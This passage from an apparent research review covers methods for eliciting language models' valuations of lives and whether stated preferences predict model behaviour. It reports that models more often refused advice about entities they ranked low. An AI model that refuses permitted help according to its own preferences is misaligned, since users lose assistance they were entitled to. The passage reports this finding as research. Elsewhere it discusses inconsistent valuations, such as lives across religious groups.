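Ford and colleagues collected 15 answers to each question and checked 48 such predictions per model. Depending on the model, 42% to 88% of the predictions differed from the direct answer by more than chance would explain. In 2% to 13%, the two methods clearly favoured different purchases. Rating scales can't explain the disagreement, because all the answers were in dollars. But the second question is harder, so some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in working out the price change.

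The answers were not fully consistent even when all the questions were side by side. The price change from A to C should equal the change from A to B plus the change from B to C. Depending on the model, the two differed by more than chance in 6% to 69% of the tests, though the gap was usually smaller than in the comparison with single-item answers.

### Which mode deserves more trust?

The best argument for joint evaluation is that it makes the number of lives easy to use, and nearly everyone agrees that this number should count. Few people who had seen both programmes would defend valuing 1,000 lives only 1.4 times as much as 100.

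Joint evaluation can also distort judgments, because people comparing options can exaggerate the differences between them, and the range of options on a list can affect the scale used to judge each one. Zhou and Ackerman published fitted utilities that show how much the set of outcomes may affect the values a model assigns to saving lives. In a set that mixed humans with other animals, Kimi K2.5's utility was 1.82 for saving two humans and 2.36 for saving 60, a gain of 0.54 for 30 times as many people. If utility rose with the logarithm of the number saved, a thousandfold increase would add about twice as much, or 1.1. But in a set about religious groups, the model's utility was −2.27 for saving one Christian and 2.29 for saving 1,000 Hindus, a gap of 4.56.

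Part of that gap may reflect a preference between the religions. Zhou and Ackerman also fitted each set separately, so a point of utility may not mean the same thing in both. An analyst who ignored both possibilities would conclude from the slopes that the same model values additional human lives about four times as much in one set as in the other.

A model's choices may come from several rankings rather than one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested open-weight models on every pair in four sets of items, including dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare. Several underlying rankings predicted the choices better than one.

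A third view is that researchers should present outcomes to the model the way it will encounter them in use. Separate ratings are the better guide to what a model will do when it screens requests for emergency aid as they arrive, since it handles one case at a time, while joint evaluation is better for a model that helps a health ministry choose among five vaccines, since it compares them all together.

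Matching the rating format to the way a model will be used helps to forecast what the model will do, but doesn't show what it should do. If the screening model gives nearly the same score to a village of 100 and a city of 10,000, separate ratings will reveal that fault accurately, but the developer would still want to fix it.

Marks and Vollberg argue that there is no neutral way for a financial agent to value money. It could maximise average returns, follow its own ratings, or follow the preferences of its user, who may dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The case for following the user is weaker when the choice is about lives, because other people bear the consequences.

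Joint evaluation is therefore the better starting point for deciding how much the number of lives should count, provided the answer stays stable when the other options change. Separate evaluation is better for predicting how a system will behave when it sees one case at a time. Numbers from either method need further checks before they can be safely added or multiplied.

### Do elicited preferences predict behaviour?

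Preferences seem to predict behaviour best when the behaviour resembles the question that revealed them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities a user might donate to. In separate prompts, they asked the models which of two entities the user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, their allocations correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

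The link was much weaker when the models answered reading questions whose correct answers would supposedly earn money for one named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they favoured the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex agentic tasks. These prompts named one entity instead of two, but they also asked for something very different from advice, so the weaker link may not be due to the number of options shown.

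Zhou and Ackerman's study is more relevant to numbers of lives. Within each religion, nationality and animal species, the models' fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). Yet the promises didn't improve the models' writing, even when 1,000 lives were at stake. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in writing quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help.

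When the competition would fund something harmful, judges preferred the resulting text in only 40.5% of comparisons with text written for no stated cause. A promised outcome could therefore affect the writing, but the model's own ranking of ordinary outcomes did not predict the effect. In an exploratory experiment, however, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Utilities may therefore still affect other kinds of work, even though they did not predict writing quality.

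How closely a model's preferences appear to match its behaviour also depends on which answers researchers let it give. Mahajan and colleagues compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They drew the stated ranking from abstract questions about which value should take priority, and the revealed ranking from 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported different values.

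| Answers allowed in abstract questions | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher in general, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues removed neutral answers before calculating the rankings. In the abstract questions, the remaining answers showed clear preferences, which better predicted each model's forced choices. In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The low match in the last row is therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values. The high match in the middle row also depends partly on leaving out neutral answers.

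Researchers can also infer values from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four model configurations for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. If a model starts to diagnose the disease once its estimated probability passes 10%, it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harm from each error is equal at that point (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Yamin and colleagues fitted these weights across many patients, along with a weight for deferring the decision.

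The inferred costs described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated costs did. This evidence concerns medical errors rather than numbers of lives, but the method uses no rating scale and separates the probability a model assigns to an outcome from the cost it assigns to that outcome.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games. It fitted preferences to models' answers to questions, then used them to predict the final round, where no later moves could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model kept for itself.

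*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and found, among other patterns, that they tended to avoid tedious work. Having to do the chosen task gives the choice real consequences for the model. Researchers can't do the same with rescues, because a model's answers in an experiment don't save anyone.

### Can better questions fix the problem?

The simplest remedy is to state the same scale endpoints in every separate prompt. This should help if models' ratings are flat because the range is unclear, as it did for students rating exam scores, but it won't help if a model has too few usable scores to tell small rescues apart.

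A researcher could instead put the same reference outcome in every prompt. For instance, the prompt could assign 100 points to saving 100 people, then ask how many points to give to saving 1,000, with no upper limit on the score. This makes the evaluation joint, but the reference stays the same whichever other rescues are in the experiment. The researcher should repeat the questions with a different reference, such as saving 10 people. If the ratio between the values of saving 100 and 1,000 people changes, the reference is affecting the answers.

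Including a reference risks turning the question into arithmetic. A model can calculate that 1,000 is ten times 100 and answer 1,000 points, much as GPT-5 nano copied sums of money from the list. The answer would be proportional but might not predict what the model does when a decision also involves cost, risk or different groups of people.

Combining ratings with comparisons can catch this. Ratings give a provisional order, and gambles between rescues help show how far apart the outcomes are. A researcher can then look for one set of utilities that fits all the answers, as Ford and colleagues did with prices. Their best-fitting utilities were still off by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Reporting only the fitted utilities would have hidden those errors.

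Ford and colleagues recommend running such a check on the items a system will actually handle and comparing its answers with people's where possible. People are inconsistent too, so the comparison would show whether the model is more inconsistent than the people it stands in for.

Telling a model which values to follow is less promising. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of 16 values in its instructions, its choices often matched the ranking less well than they had without it, and Claude models consistently got worse. Yamin and colleagues also found that models struggled to adopt costs specified in a prompt. An instruction to count every life equally might be easier to follow because it is a single rule, but researchers would need to test it on both choices and ratings.

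Reporting results separately for each mode takes little work and can expose a false exchange rate. If a model values one life in group A as much as 1.8 lives in group B, its ratings for equal rescues should differ by 10% when outcomes are rated separately (exponent 0.16) and by about 79% when they are rated in a list (exponent 0.98). A researcher who finds a 10% gap in both modes would get a rate of 1.8 from the separate ratings and 1.1 from the list. Reporting both rates would show that the model has no exchange rate that holds across the two modes, which an average would hide.
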